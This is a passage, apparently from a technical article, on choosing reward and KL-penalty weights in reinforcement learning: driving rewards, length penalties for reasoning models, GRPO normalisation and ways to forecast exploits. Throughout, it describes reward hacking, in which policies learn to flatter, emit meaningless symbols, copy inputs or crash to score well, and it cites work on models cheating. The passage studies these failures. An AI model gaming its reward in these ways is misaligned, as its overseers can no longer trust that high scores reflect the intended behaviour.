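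| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Distance to earn back the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 2 m |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 31 m |
| Roundabout driving | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 1.1 m |
| City driving at 30 km/h | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.8 m |

In all four, a completed trip scores highest, so crashing would never improve a perfect driver's score. For an imperfect driver, the weights determine how often the car can crash before staying parked would score higher.

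The two rewards that passed the first check set this limit very low. One, for crossing junctions with a poor view, gave 0.8 for a completed trip of about 20 metres, −1 for a parked car and −10.1 for a crash halfway. A completed trip therefore scored 1.8 points more than staying parked, and a crash scored 9.1 points less. Driving scored better than parking if the car completed more than about five trips per crash, which means it crashed less than once every 110 metres. For the other, stricter reward, the limit was one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

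Knox and colleagues also estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives between crashes. The stricter reward would still score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager, which implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but no plausible change in the assumptions would close a gap that large.

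A large enough crash penalty would close this loophole, but the car may then learn not to drive at all. To be as safe as the drunk teenager in the junction task, the car would have to complete about 100,000 trips per crash, which would require a penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10. Early in training, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred would then score far better by never moving, like the robot vacuum on its charger. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small crash penalty that rises to its proper value as the driving improves.

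They also found that at least 13 of 19 driving papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving rather than the results of good driving. One reward penalized lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described how they set their weights used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked right.

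### Weights that suit only one algorithm

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of this habit in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

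One such reward gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Agents trained on it with the algorithm DDQN reached an average true score of 232,055 over all of training, while agents trained on it with A2C, another common algorithm, reached 107. The difference was smaller in thirty further runs, which averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

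This reward was an extreme case, but rankings of rewards were unreliable in general. Booth and colleagues ranked 107 rewards by how well agents learned from them, once for each of four algorithms. The rank correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing only the learning rate, or how much later rewards counted, gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 across 5,196 rewards. An engineer who tunes the weights and then switches algorithms may have to tune them again.

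They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this world. Only 47% submitted one whose best policy was correct for every position of the food and water. Most scored how good each situation seemed on its own, without considering how the points would add up. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty. With that participant's other weights, the best policy was to stand by the water and drink forever.

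Another participant's reward worked when the food and water were close together, but when they were at opposite corners, the best policy was again to stay by the water. With the same weights, the longer walk made the intended behaviour less rewarding.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. These results come from a single toy world, so the percentages may not carry over to larger tasks. Still, it's worrying that experts made these mistakes even with only four numbers to set.

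In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) also blame many exploits on designers who misjudge how small rewards add up. Their method keeps the flawed reward and learns a correction. It trains an agent, collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and uses them to lower the reward where it was too high. On tasks from Pan and colleagues, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The experiments simulated these preferences from the true reward, and real people's preferences might be less consistent.

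### A price on every token

Language models trained to reason can write thousands of tokens even for simple questions, which is slow and expensive. A common remedy is to reward correctness and subtract a penalty for length. If λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens, the average score is

J = share correct − λ × length in thousands of tokens

Suppose a model can answer a maths problem in three ways. A long answer is correct 90% of the time and takes 4,000 tokens, a short one is correct 60% of the time and takes 500, and a bare guess is correct 5% of the time and takes 5. By the switching-point formula, the long answer has the highest expected reward when the length penalty per 1,000 tokens is below 0.30/3.5, or about 0.086. The short answer has the highest from there up to 0.55/0.495, or about 1.11, and the guess does above that.

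These points move with the difficulty of the problem:

| Problem | Long answer | Short answer | Guess | Long wins below | Guess wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99%, 4,000 tokens | 95%, 500 | 30%, 5 | 0.011 | 1.31 |
| Medium | 90%, 4,000 tokens | 60%, 500 | 5%, 5 | 0.086 | 1.11 |
| Very hard | 10%, 16,000 tokens | 1%, 500 | 0.5%, 5 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

At λ = 0.05, the best policy answers easy problems briefly, works through medium ones and guesses at very hard ones. No single weight gives short answers to easy problems and long answers to very hard ones, because λ would have to be both above 0.011 and below 0.006. Both kinds of problem have low switching points because thousands of extra tokens add little accuracy.

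*PACE* (2026) derives a limit on the weight λ. When an instant wrong answer scores zero, a correct answer that needs L thousand tokens scores higher only if λ is below 1/L. The limit is 0.25 for 4,000 tokens and 0.0625 for 16,000. *PACE* therefore raises the penalty on problems that the model usually solves and lowers it on those it usually fails.

*SmartThinker* (2026) instead requires that training never discourage a correct answer for being long. GRPO compares each attempt with the average score, which is high when nearly every attempt is correct, so even a small length penalty can push a long correct answer below it. Suppose the longest correct answer scores 0.8 less than average on length. The length penalty's weight can then be at most 0.625 if half of the attempts are wrong, but only 0.078 if one in sixteen is.

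On easy problems, *PACE* allows a heavy penalty on long answers, while *SmartThinker* allows only a light one. The choice between them depends on whether the designers want to discourage long answers to easy questions, as they often do.

### Experiments with the length weight

Training runs show a similar split between easy and hard problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compared penalty weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and answers got shorter with each increase. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, raising the weight to 0.3 improved accuracy to 86.5%. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.5, a small difference for a set of only 30 problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty on every reasoning step badly hurt accuracy on AIME problems. Dividing the penalty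 unevenly among the steps cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens at the same accuracy.

*ExpThink* (2026) varied how much of the reward a correct answer kept if it was too long. When long correct answers kept none of the reward, they scored the same as wrong ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong. Its accuracy was 43.6% on MATH-500 and 7.9% on AIME 2024. When long correct answers kept half of the reward, accuracy was 82.2% and 28.8%. Letting them keep 70% raised accuracy on most tests by another 2 to 7 percentage points, but made answers over 50% longer.

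In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a weight of 1.0 made answers much shorter but improved performance little over the original model. Lowering the weight improved performance at first, but lowering it further only made answers longer. The researchers chose 0.33, near the point where performance stopped improving.

The right weight also depends on the model. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on simple school problems with a length penalty. The larger model shortened its answers much more, probably because it could solve these problems with hardly any reasoning. It also wrote much less on competition problems, where the missing reasoning might have helped.

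*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that answers became too long both when the length reward had less weight than the accuracy reward and when it had more. Raising the weight on brevity can't make the best solution longer, so training must have ended at a different solution. The paper points out that accuracy is either 0 or 1 while the length reward varies over a narrower range, so accuracy still dominates. That could explain why a heavier length reward had little effect, but not why it made answers longer.

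### Wrong answers and collapse

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026) studied training runs that successfully shorten answers for hundreds of steps and then collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers and varied a second weight that applied to the length of wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

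| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 tokens | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 tokens | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any penalty on the length of wrong answers leads to collapse. Across all the methods they compared, all eight with such a continuous penalty collapsed, against one of the six without. The table alone is weaker evidence, because one of the two runs with a weight of zero collapsed as badly as the rest, and the run with the highest weight took longest to collapse. The paper is also inconsistent about the term's sign. The explanation describes a penalty on long wrong answers,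 but the printed formula penalizes short ones more, which would fit the longer answers at a weight of 0.10.

Lee and colleagues also trained the model with a plain length penalty on all answers, equivalent to about 0.037 per 1,000 tokens. The model scored 86.8% with 3,279 tokens at step 400, but only 68.0% with 561 tokens by step 1,200. Applying the reward formula to these test results gives about 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end, which is below the untrained model's 0.68. So the collapsed model probably did not maximize even the flawed reward, and a switching-point calculation would not have predicted the collapse. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the way GRPO rescales rewards. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length.

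Their own method rewards brevity only in correct answers and weakens that reward when accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels.

The same rescaling affects format rewards. Suppose one of two attempts earns nothing and the other earns 1 point for using the right format. After GRPO's rescaling, the better attempt has an advantage of 0.71. If it earns a second point for being correct, its advantage is still 0.71, so training reinforces it no more strongly. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Separate rescaling improved both format and correctness when the researchers trained a model to call software tools.

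## Why the written coefficient is not the weight that acts

GRPO's rescaling can change how much a reward counts even though its weight stays the same, and the same can happen to penalties. A coefficient affects training only through the gradient that its term adds to the score, and other parts of the training program can strengthen, weaken, cancel or reverse that gradient.

### Only ratios count

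The formula for the best policy showed that only the ratio of the reward to β affects the optimum. If a program multiplies every reward by a, the weight that determines the best policy is β/a, as Song and Zhu note in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026). A β of 0.02 with 4 points for a correct answer is equivalent to a β of 0.005 with 1 point.

Even the right ratio describes only the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose its next step from a short list, so they could count how often it chose each option. By the log-odds formula for the optimal policy, a reward difference of 0.3 should shift the log-odds of two options by 0.3/β, which is 0.8 in each round of training at β = 0.375. The measured shifts were about a third as large, as if β were 3.0 times its written value in one task and 3.5 times in another.

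Song and Zhu attribute this to unfinished training. The measured weight was close to the written one when β was 1.5 or more, where the optimum is nearer to the starting point. It was also close at β = 0.375 when they trained for eight times as many steps per round. So a short run with a small β can resemble a long run with a larger one.

### Two ways to estimate the KL

Calculating the exact KL would require the probability of every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the model happens to sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's, they are

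K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the earlier greeting example, the reference model says "Hello" and "Hi" equally often and the trained model says "Hello" 90% of the time:

| Sampled greeting | How often | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 90% | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Hi | 10% | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Both averages equal the true KL. Many programs use K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

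The average is the sum of each token's probability multiplied by its estimate. Changing the parameters changes both, so the correct gradient has two parts. A program that subtracts the estimate from the reward computes only the part that comes from the changing probabilities. It treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised tokens rarer. A program that adds the estimate to the loss computes only the part that comes from the changing estimate, and ignores that the model will now sample different tokens.

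### A penalty that cancels out

Let p be the probability of "Hello". The K1 estimate is ln(p/0.5) for "Hello" and ln((1 − p)/0.5) for "Hi", and the slopes of these with respect to p are 1/p and −1/(1 − p). The average slope when K1 is in the loss is therefore

p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 1 − 1 = 0

The same happens with any number of tokens, because their probabilities add up to 1, so the changes in them add up to 0. The reference model also drops out of the calculation. A program with K1 in the loss can print a sensible KL at every step, even though the KL term penalises nothing on average and only adds random noise that grows with β.

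The table gives the average slope for all four combinations at p = 0.9. A positive slope means the penalty pulls the model back towards 50/50. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models.

| Estimator | Added to | Slope | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | 2.20 (correct) | stable |
| K1 | loss | 0 | unstable |
| K3 | reward | −2.25 | collapsed |
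| K3 | loss | 4.44 | stable |

With K3 in the reward, the slope has the wrong sign. The rare "Hi" gets a penalty of 2.39 and the common "Hello" only 0.14, so training makes "Hi" even rarer and moves the model further from the reference. With K3 in the loss, the slope has the right sign but is about twice as large as it should be. Using K3 in both places adds the two slopes, and −2.25 + 4.44 = 2.19 is correct apart from rounding.

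Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of the weights in between. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as the calculation predicts. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every weight.

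The other two combinations were stable at all four weights, and smaller weights gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the correct gradient. But if K3 in the loss penalises more strongly at the same β, as it does in the greeting example, some of the gain may come from the weaker penalty of K1 in the reward. Comparing the two at the same measured KL would help separate these explanations.

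### Rollouts from an older model

These calculations assume that the current model wrote the rollouts. An older version often wrote them, because the program makes several updates from one batch or generates text while training continues. To estimate an average for the current model, the program should multiply each token's contribution by an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one.

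In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO applies the importance weight, a token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, to the reward term but not to the KL term. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 20%, its KL estimate should be doubled, but GRPO leaves it unchanged. If the probability has halved, GRPO counts the estimate twice as much as it should.

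The correction multiplies K3 by the importance weight. This helps even when the rollouts are fresh. The importance weight is then 1, but it still changes with the parameters, so its gradient supplies the part of the gradient that is missing when K3 is used as a loss.

One version of the method scored 50.7% on the AIME 2025 maths competition at the end of training, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO. That version also used different clipping and regularly reset the reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

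The correction works token by token. A fully correct weight for a whole answer would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, and this product can be enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that only two kinds of update rule in a broad family keep a model at the optimum once it is there. One kind uses these whole-answer weights, and the other combines KL regularisation with a particular baseline.

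*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) constructs an estimator for the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's choices. The estimator's value and gradient are both correct on average.

A penalty can still be useful when its estimate has errors. Shah and colleagues also trained models with β = 0.005 on rollouts that were many updates old, where all four combinations have the wrong gradient. Training was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it.

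### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem and divides by the standard deviation, σ, of the rewards. Doubling every reward also doubles σ, so the result doesn't change. If the KL penalty is in the loss, doubling the rewards is therefore not equivalent to halving the penalty's coefficient, β, as it would be without the division by σ. The penalty's weight relative to the reward depends on both β and how much the rewards vary on each problem.

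When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model with success rate p has

σ = √(p(1 − p))

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division multiplies the reward term by 1/σ but leaves the KL term unchanged. By the ratio rule, this is the same as leaving the reward alone and multiplying β by σ.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives exact formulas for groups of any size. The table uses them to compare a problem the model solves half the time with one it solves 2% of the time. The last three rows show which β would give the same balance without the division if the written β is 0.01.

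| | Solved 50% | Solved 2% |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | 1 | 7 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1 | −0.14 |
| Groups of eight with equal rewards | 0.8% | 85% |
| Equivalent β, very large groups | 0.005 | 0.0014 |
| Equivalent β, groups of eight | 0.0054 | 0.0039 |
| Equivalent β, groups of eight, dropping those with equal rewards | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |

With very large groups, the penalty on the hard problem is 3.6 times weaker relative to the reward. If the model learns to solve that problem half the time, the penalty becomes 3.6 times stronger, though β hasn't changed.

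Groups of eight reduce the difference, because 85% of groups on the hard problem (solved 2% of the time) contain only wrong answers. The advantages in these groups are all zero, so only the KL penalty acts. On a set of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would have no reward signal. He et al. warn that such groups increase the relative weight of the KL and entropy terms, and exclude them from training. But this also removes the KL penalty from most groups on hard problems, so the equivalent β for the hard problem falls to 0.0006.

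Division also makes the balance more even in another sense. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the KL between the starting model and the best policy when β is large. With undivided rewards, the KL is roughly p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is about 13 times larger for the problem solved half the time than for the one solved 2% of the time. With divided rewards, it is about 1/(2β²) for both.

A program can avoid these differences between problems by using one standard deviation for all of them. Every reward is then multiplied by the same factor, so β keeps the same relative strength on each problem. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this option with the usual method.

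The choice may not matter much in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school maths problems. Removing the division, along with a correction for answer length, gave 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

Dividing by σ matters more when the KL penalty is part of the reward. Yao and colleagues subtracted the penalty before GRPO's division, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tested. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward was the best combination, but their main runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by σ.

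When every answer in a group is wrong, every task reward is zero, so the only differences come from the penalties. If one answer's penalty is β × 2 and another's is β × 3, dividing by the standard deviation cancels β and gives advantages of 1 and −1. A β of 0.001 then has the same effect as a β of 1, and the penalty produces advantages as large as those the task reward produces on a problem the model solves half the time.

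Yao and colleagues therefore subtract the penalty after the division. They also include in each token's penalty the KL of the tokens after it, because an early choice can lead to text that is unlikely under the reference model. Their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 63.9% of AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% with the usual penalty in the loss. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better on the same test (46.5% against 41.1%).

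### The distance already travelled

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model in stages, with a higher limit on answer length at each stage. They used a KL penalty with β = 0.001 in the first stage, then compared 0.001 with 0 in the second. The reference model in the second stage was still the model from before the first.

With β = 0.001, the KL fell rapidly towards zero in the second stage, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little once the model was close to the reference again. He et al. therefore set β to 0 for all the models they released.

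The greeting example suggests why the same β could allow progress in one stage and prevent it in the next. The table shows the slope of the penalty as the model moves away from 50/50, for the exact KL and for K3 in the loss, which He and colleagues used:

| Probability of "Hello" | Exact KL | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 49 |

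If "Hello" earns 0.1 points more than "Hi", the expected reward has a slope of 0.1 at every probability of "Hello". The penalty has no slope at the starting point, so at first any β allows the model to move. The first stage began there, but the second began some distance away, where the penalty pulled the model back immediately.

Distance is probably only part of the explanation. The pull weakens as the model returns, so a fall almost to zero suggests that the reward also pushed only weakly in the second stage. The longer answer limit may have contributed too, and this was a single comparison on one model.

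Resetting the reference to the current model, as Ackermann and colleagues did, would have removed the initial pull. Song and Zhu reset it after every round, and Zhang and colleagues reset it after a set number of steps or when the KL divergence passes a limit.

### What to report instead

Copying a coefficient from another paper or codebase therefore doesn't reproduce the balance between the task objective and the auxiliary term. A β of 0.001 held back He and colleagues' model, while a β of 0.005 kept Shah and colleagues' training stable on old rollouts. Moving the KL estimate from the reward to the loss can turn the same β from a working penalty into noise, and in some training libraries this is only a settings change. Similarly, the effect of an entropy bonus depends on the training data, and the effect of a VAE's β depends on the decoder's noise variance.

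A paper can make its coefficient much easier to interpret by also giving

- the range of the rewards and how the program rescales them
- the KL estimator, where the program adds it, and whether it uses importance weights
- the group size, the share of groups with equal rewards, and whether the program drops them
- the reference model and how often it changes.

Even with these details, readers need measurements from the run to tell how strong the penalty was. The most direct measurement is the size of each term's gradient, taken separately at several points in training and on both easy and hard problems. The size of each term in the loss is a poor substitute. With K1 in the loss, the KL term can be large while its average gradient is zero. In GRPO, the reward term can be zero while its gradient is large, because the advantages in each group add up to zero.

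Papers should also report how the KL from the original model changed during training, and whether the figure is per token or per answer. A KL of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a 1,000-token answer. When the possible choices are few enough to count, researchers can estimate the acting weight as Song and Zhu did, by dividing the difference in reward between two choices by the measured shift in their log-odds.

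## Predicting the outcome before training

Finding a good weight through full training runs takes a lot of computing, which a forecast would save. A complete forecast would give the weight at which the winning solution changes, the exploit that wins, and the point in training at which it takes over. Most methods predict only one or two of these. In the flattery example, the formula for the best policy gives exactly the weights at which the winning solution changes, but it doesn't show whether a model would start flattering at step 50 or step 5,000.

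### Scoring suspected exploits by hand

The quickest method, which takes minutes, is to list the intended behaviour and every suspected exploit, estimate each one's scores, and apply the switching-point formula. A comparison of this kind showed that most of the published driving rewards gave a crash a higher score than a parked car.

With a KL penalty, the formula requires the reference model's probability for the exploit. An engineer can calculate this probability for any reply written out in full, but that reply is usually only one of many versions of the exploit. Suppose the flattery in the earlier example, with a total probability of 0.001, comes in 1,000 equally likely wordings. An engineer who used the probability of a single wording would calculate a switching point of β = 0.016 instead of the correct 0.038.

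The list also has to be complete. A designer who thought of the meaningless symbols but not of flattery would calculate a switching point of 0.018 and might choose β = 0.03 to be safe. The best policy would then flatter in four replies out of five. The linear VAE is a rare exception, because the calculation of its collapse threshold covers every possible solution.

### Sampling the reference model

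The reference model can supply the list instead. An engineer samples many answers from it, scores each one with the reward R, and weights it by exp(R/β). The weighted shares estimate the best policy at that β, and the same answers can be reweighted for any other β.

To see what the model would write, the engineer can draw a small group of answers and pick one with probability proportional to these weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this procedure, called soft best-of-n.

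The table shows the prediction we would typically make from 10,000 samples in the flattery example. About ten of the samples would be flattering replies, but there would be only a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them contained the symbols.

| β | Forecast from samples | True best policy | KL | e to the power of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% good | 96% good | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 80% flattery | 80% flattery | 5.3 | 210 |
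| 0.01 | 100% flattery | 82% flattery, 18% symbols | 8.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.005 | 100% flattery | 100% symbols | 18.4 | 100 million |

The last column is a guide to how many samples the forecast needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about that many are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the rule to rare events and notes that part of the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples.

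The guide can still be too low when an exploit makes up only part of the best policy. At β = 0.05, it gives 9 samples, which would almost never include flattery, even though flattery makes up 21% of the best policy.

The required number of samples soon becomes impossibly large. A KL of 50 over a long answer would take about 5 × 10²¹ samples. So the method works only for weights that keep the model close to its reference, and not for the low weights at which the model learns rare exploits.

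Even a good sample of answers doesn't show which high-reward ones are exploits. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the "hacking threshold", the point beyond which further optimisation lowers the true reward. It needs both a true score and a proxy score for each answer, so someone has to grade the answers or trust a better grader to do it.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as optimisation increases, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This would make the search easy, but the theorem as worded covers any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. If the symbols in the flattery example were a second correct answer, the share of correct answers would rise to 96% at β = 0.1, fall to 18% at 0.01 and rise to nearly 100% at 0.005. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the higher share at 0.005.

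*Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a similar problem with estimating how often a model will cheat. So many different strings count as cheating that a search can miss the most likely ones and badly underestimate the rate. The search can also measure one kind of cheating well but overlook a more probable kind. EleutherAI considers the trend in these estimates during training a more realistic guide than their exact size.

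The opposite mistake is to favour an exploit that training may not find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to produce cheating by reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, even though the group had chosen these models for being fairly strong at coding.

### Mixing a tuned model with its reference

After one full training run, an engineer can imitate other KL weights without training again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived the method from the formula for the best policy. Training at β multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward difference/β). Raising this factor to the power m gives the factor for a KL weight of β/m. The imitation is therefore

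mixed probability ∝ reference × (tuned / reference)ᵐ

At m = 0 this is the reference model and at m = 1 it is the tuned one. Setting m to 2 imitates half the original KL weight. (Liu and colleagues write λ for m.)

In the flattery example, the reference model gives one flattering reply for every 200 good ones. The best policy at β = 0.1 gives one for every 27, so training multiplies the odds by 7.4. Setting m to 3.33 raises that factor to about 790, which means 3.9 flattering replies for each good one. This matches the direct calculation of 80% flattery for β = 0.03.

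The formula is exact for whole answers, but language models write one token at a time. The program therefore combines the two models' logits at every token:

m × tuned logit + (1 − m) × reference logit

This roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. It is also only an approximation, because the right probability for a token depends on everything that might follow it.

Suppose the reference model begins half its replies with A and half with B. After A, 1% of replies use an exploit worth 1 point and the rest earn nothing, while every reply after B earns 0.5. At β = 0.5, the best policy begins with A 28% of the time. At β = 0.1, it begins with A 60% of the time, nearly always to use the exploit. Mixing token by token with m = 5 to forecast the β = 0.1 policy amplifies the fall from 50% to 28%, giving a forecast that only 1% of replies will begin with A. The forecast can therefore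 miss an exploit whose first step usually leads to low reward, even when the tuned model is perfectly trained.

The approximation mostly worked in Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained a small model to write summaries, with a reward of 0 for a length within a set range and −1 for any other length. Retrained and mixed models got similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. An obvious exploit was to copy the input and cut it off at the right length, and summary quality fell as the length reward rose.

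They then trained a model to summarise online posts at β = 0.1 and imitated training at weights from 0.2 down to 0.01. A language model judge preferred the summaries at some of the lower weights, and retraining at those weights confirmed this preference.

In another task, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. Mixtures close to the reference added new arguments, m = 2 worked well, and m = 5 copied the arguments word for word and was partly incoherent. The copying looks like an exploit that training with a low KL weight would produce. But this example includes no model retrained at the lower weight, so some of the copying and incoherence may come from the mixing itself.

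Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, adapted the method to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. They trained the image generator SDXL at six KL weights, then used the model trained at β = 2,000 to imitate the others. PickScore is a network's estimate of how much people would like an image:

| β | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, imitated |
|---|---|---|
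| 500 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 2,000 | 0.2313 | (same model) |
| 5,000 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

The largest error is 1.3%, but the real scores differ by less than 2% across the range of weights. Relative to that spread, the imitation is much more accurate at higher weights than at lower ones. It predicted a drop at β = 1,000 that didn't happen, and overestimated the real drop at 500. Manujith and colleagues explain that imitating a higher weight interpolates between the two models, while imitating a lower one extrapolates beyond them.

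This suggests training the one model at a weight that is probably too low and working upwards. Manujith and colleagues did this with a model that had hacked its reward at β = 500, and the mixture produced images much like those of a model trained at β = 2,000. Each weight they didn't have to train at saved about 336 GPU-hours.

Other groups have built variants. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) imitates the effect of training image models with KL weights from 0.2 to 2.0. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a language model to match the mixture, which avoids doubling the time needed to generate text.

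All these methods assume that the tuned model is close to the best policy for its β. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) states this assumption in its derivation. A mixture made from a model that hasn't finished training, like those in Song and Zhu's short runs, would carry over the error in that model's acting weight.

The tuned model must also have learned something about the exploit. In theory, the ratio of tuned to reference probability gives every answer's reward. But a run that never sampled the symbols contains no information about their reward, so amplifying its changes can't reliably predict the symbols. The method also can't predict when an exploit will take over, because it imitates finished models.

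### One network for a range of weights

A single training run can also cover many weights from the start. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020) proposed a network that receives the loss weights as an extra input. For each training example, the program picks random weights, feeds them to the network with the example, and calculates the loss with those same weights (Dosovitskiy, *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, 2020). After training, the user changes the weight input to see what the network does at any weight in the sampled range. In one application, a single network covered five loss terms for repainting photographs in an artist's style.

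Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Rate VAE*, used a similar idea to map how a VAE responds to β. They train one network on values of β drawn between 0.01 and 10, and each layer scales its signals by an amount that depends on log β. They proved that, for a linear VAE, this design can represent the best solution at every β. For a larger network, one run took 5,040 seconds, compared with 38,492 for eight separate runs. On several image and text datasets, the network's trade-off between reconstruction error and KL was as good as or better than that of separately trained networks.

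But the shared network kept more of its code in use at high β than separately trained VAEs did, probably because the shared parameters carry a solution learned at low β over to values of β where a separate run would lose it. Although this helps in training a good VAE, it makes the shared network less useful for predicting when an ordinary one will collapse.

The same could happen with exploits in reinforcement learning. A shared policy might discover an exploit at a low KL weight and then use it at a higher one, where a separate run would never have tried it. The forecast would then be too pessimistic about the higher weight. A shared network can still miss exploits that its training doesn't reach. The engineer also has to choose the range of weights in advance.

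### Small trial runs

Trial runs with a small model are the only method so far that takes into account the path training takes. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes trial runs on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that each took about half an hour and cost less than a dollar.

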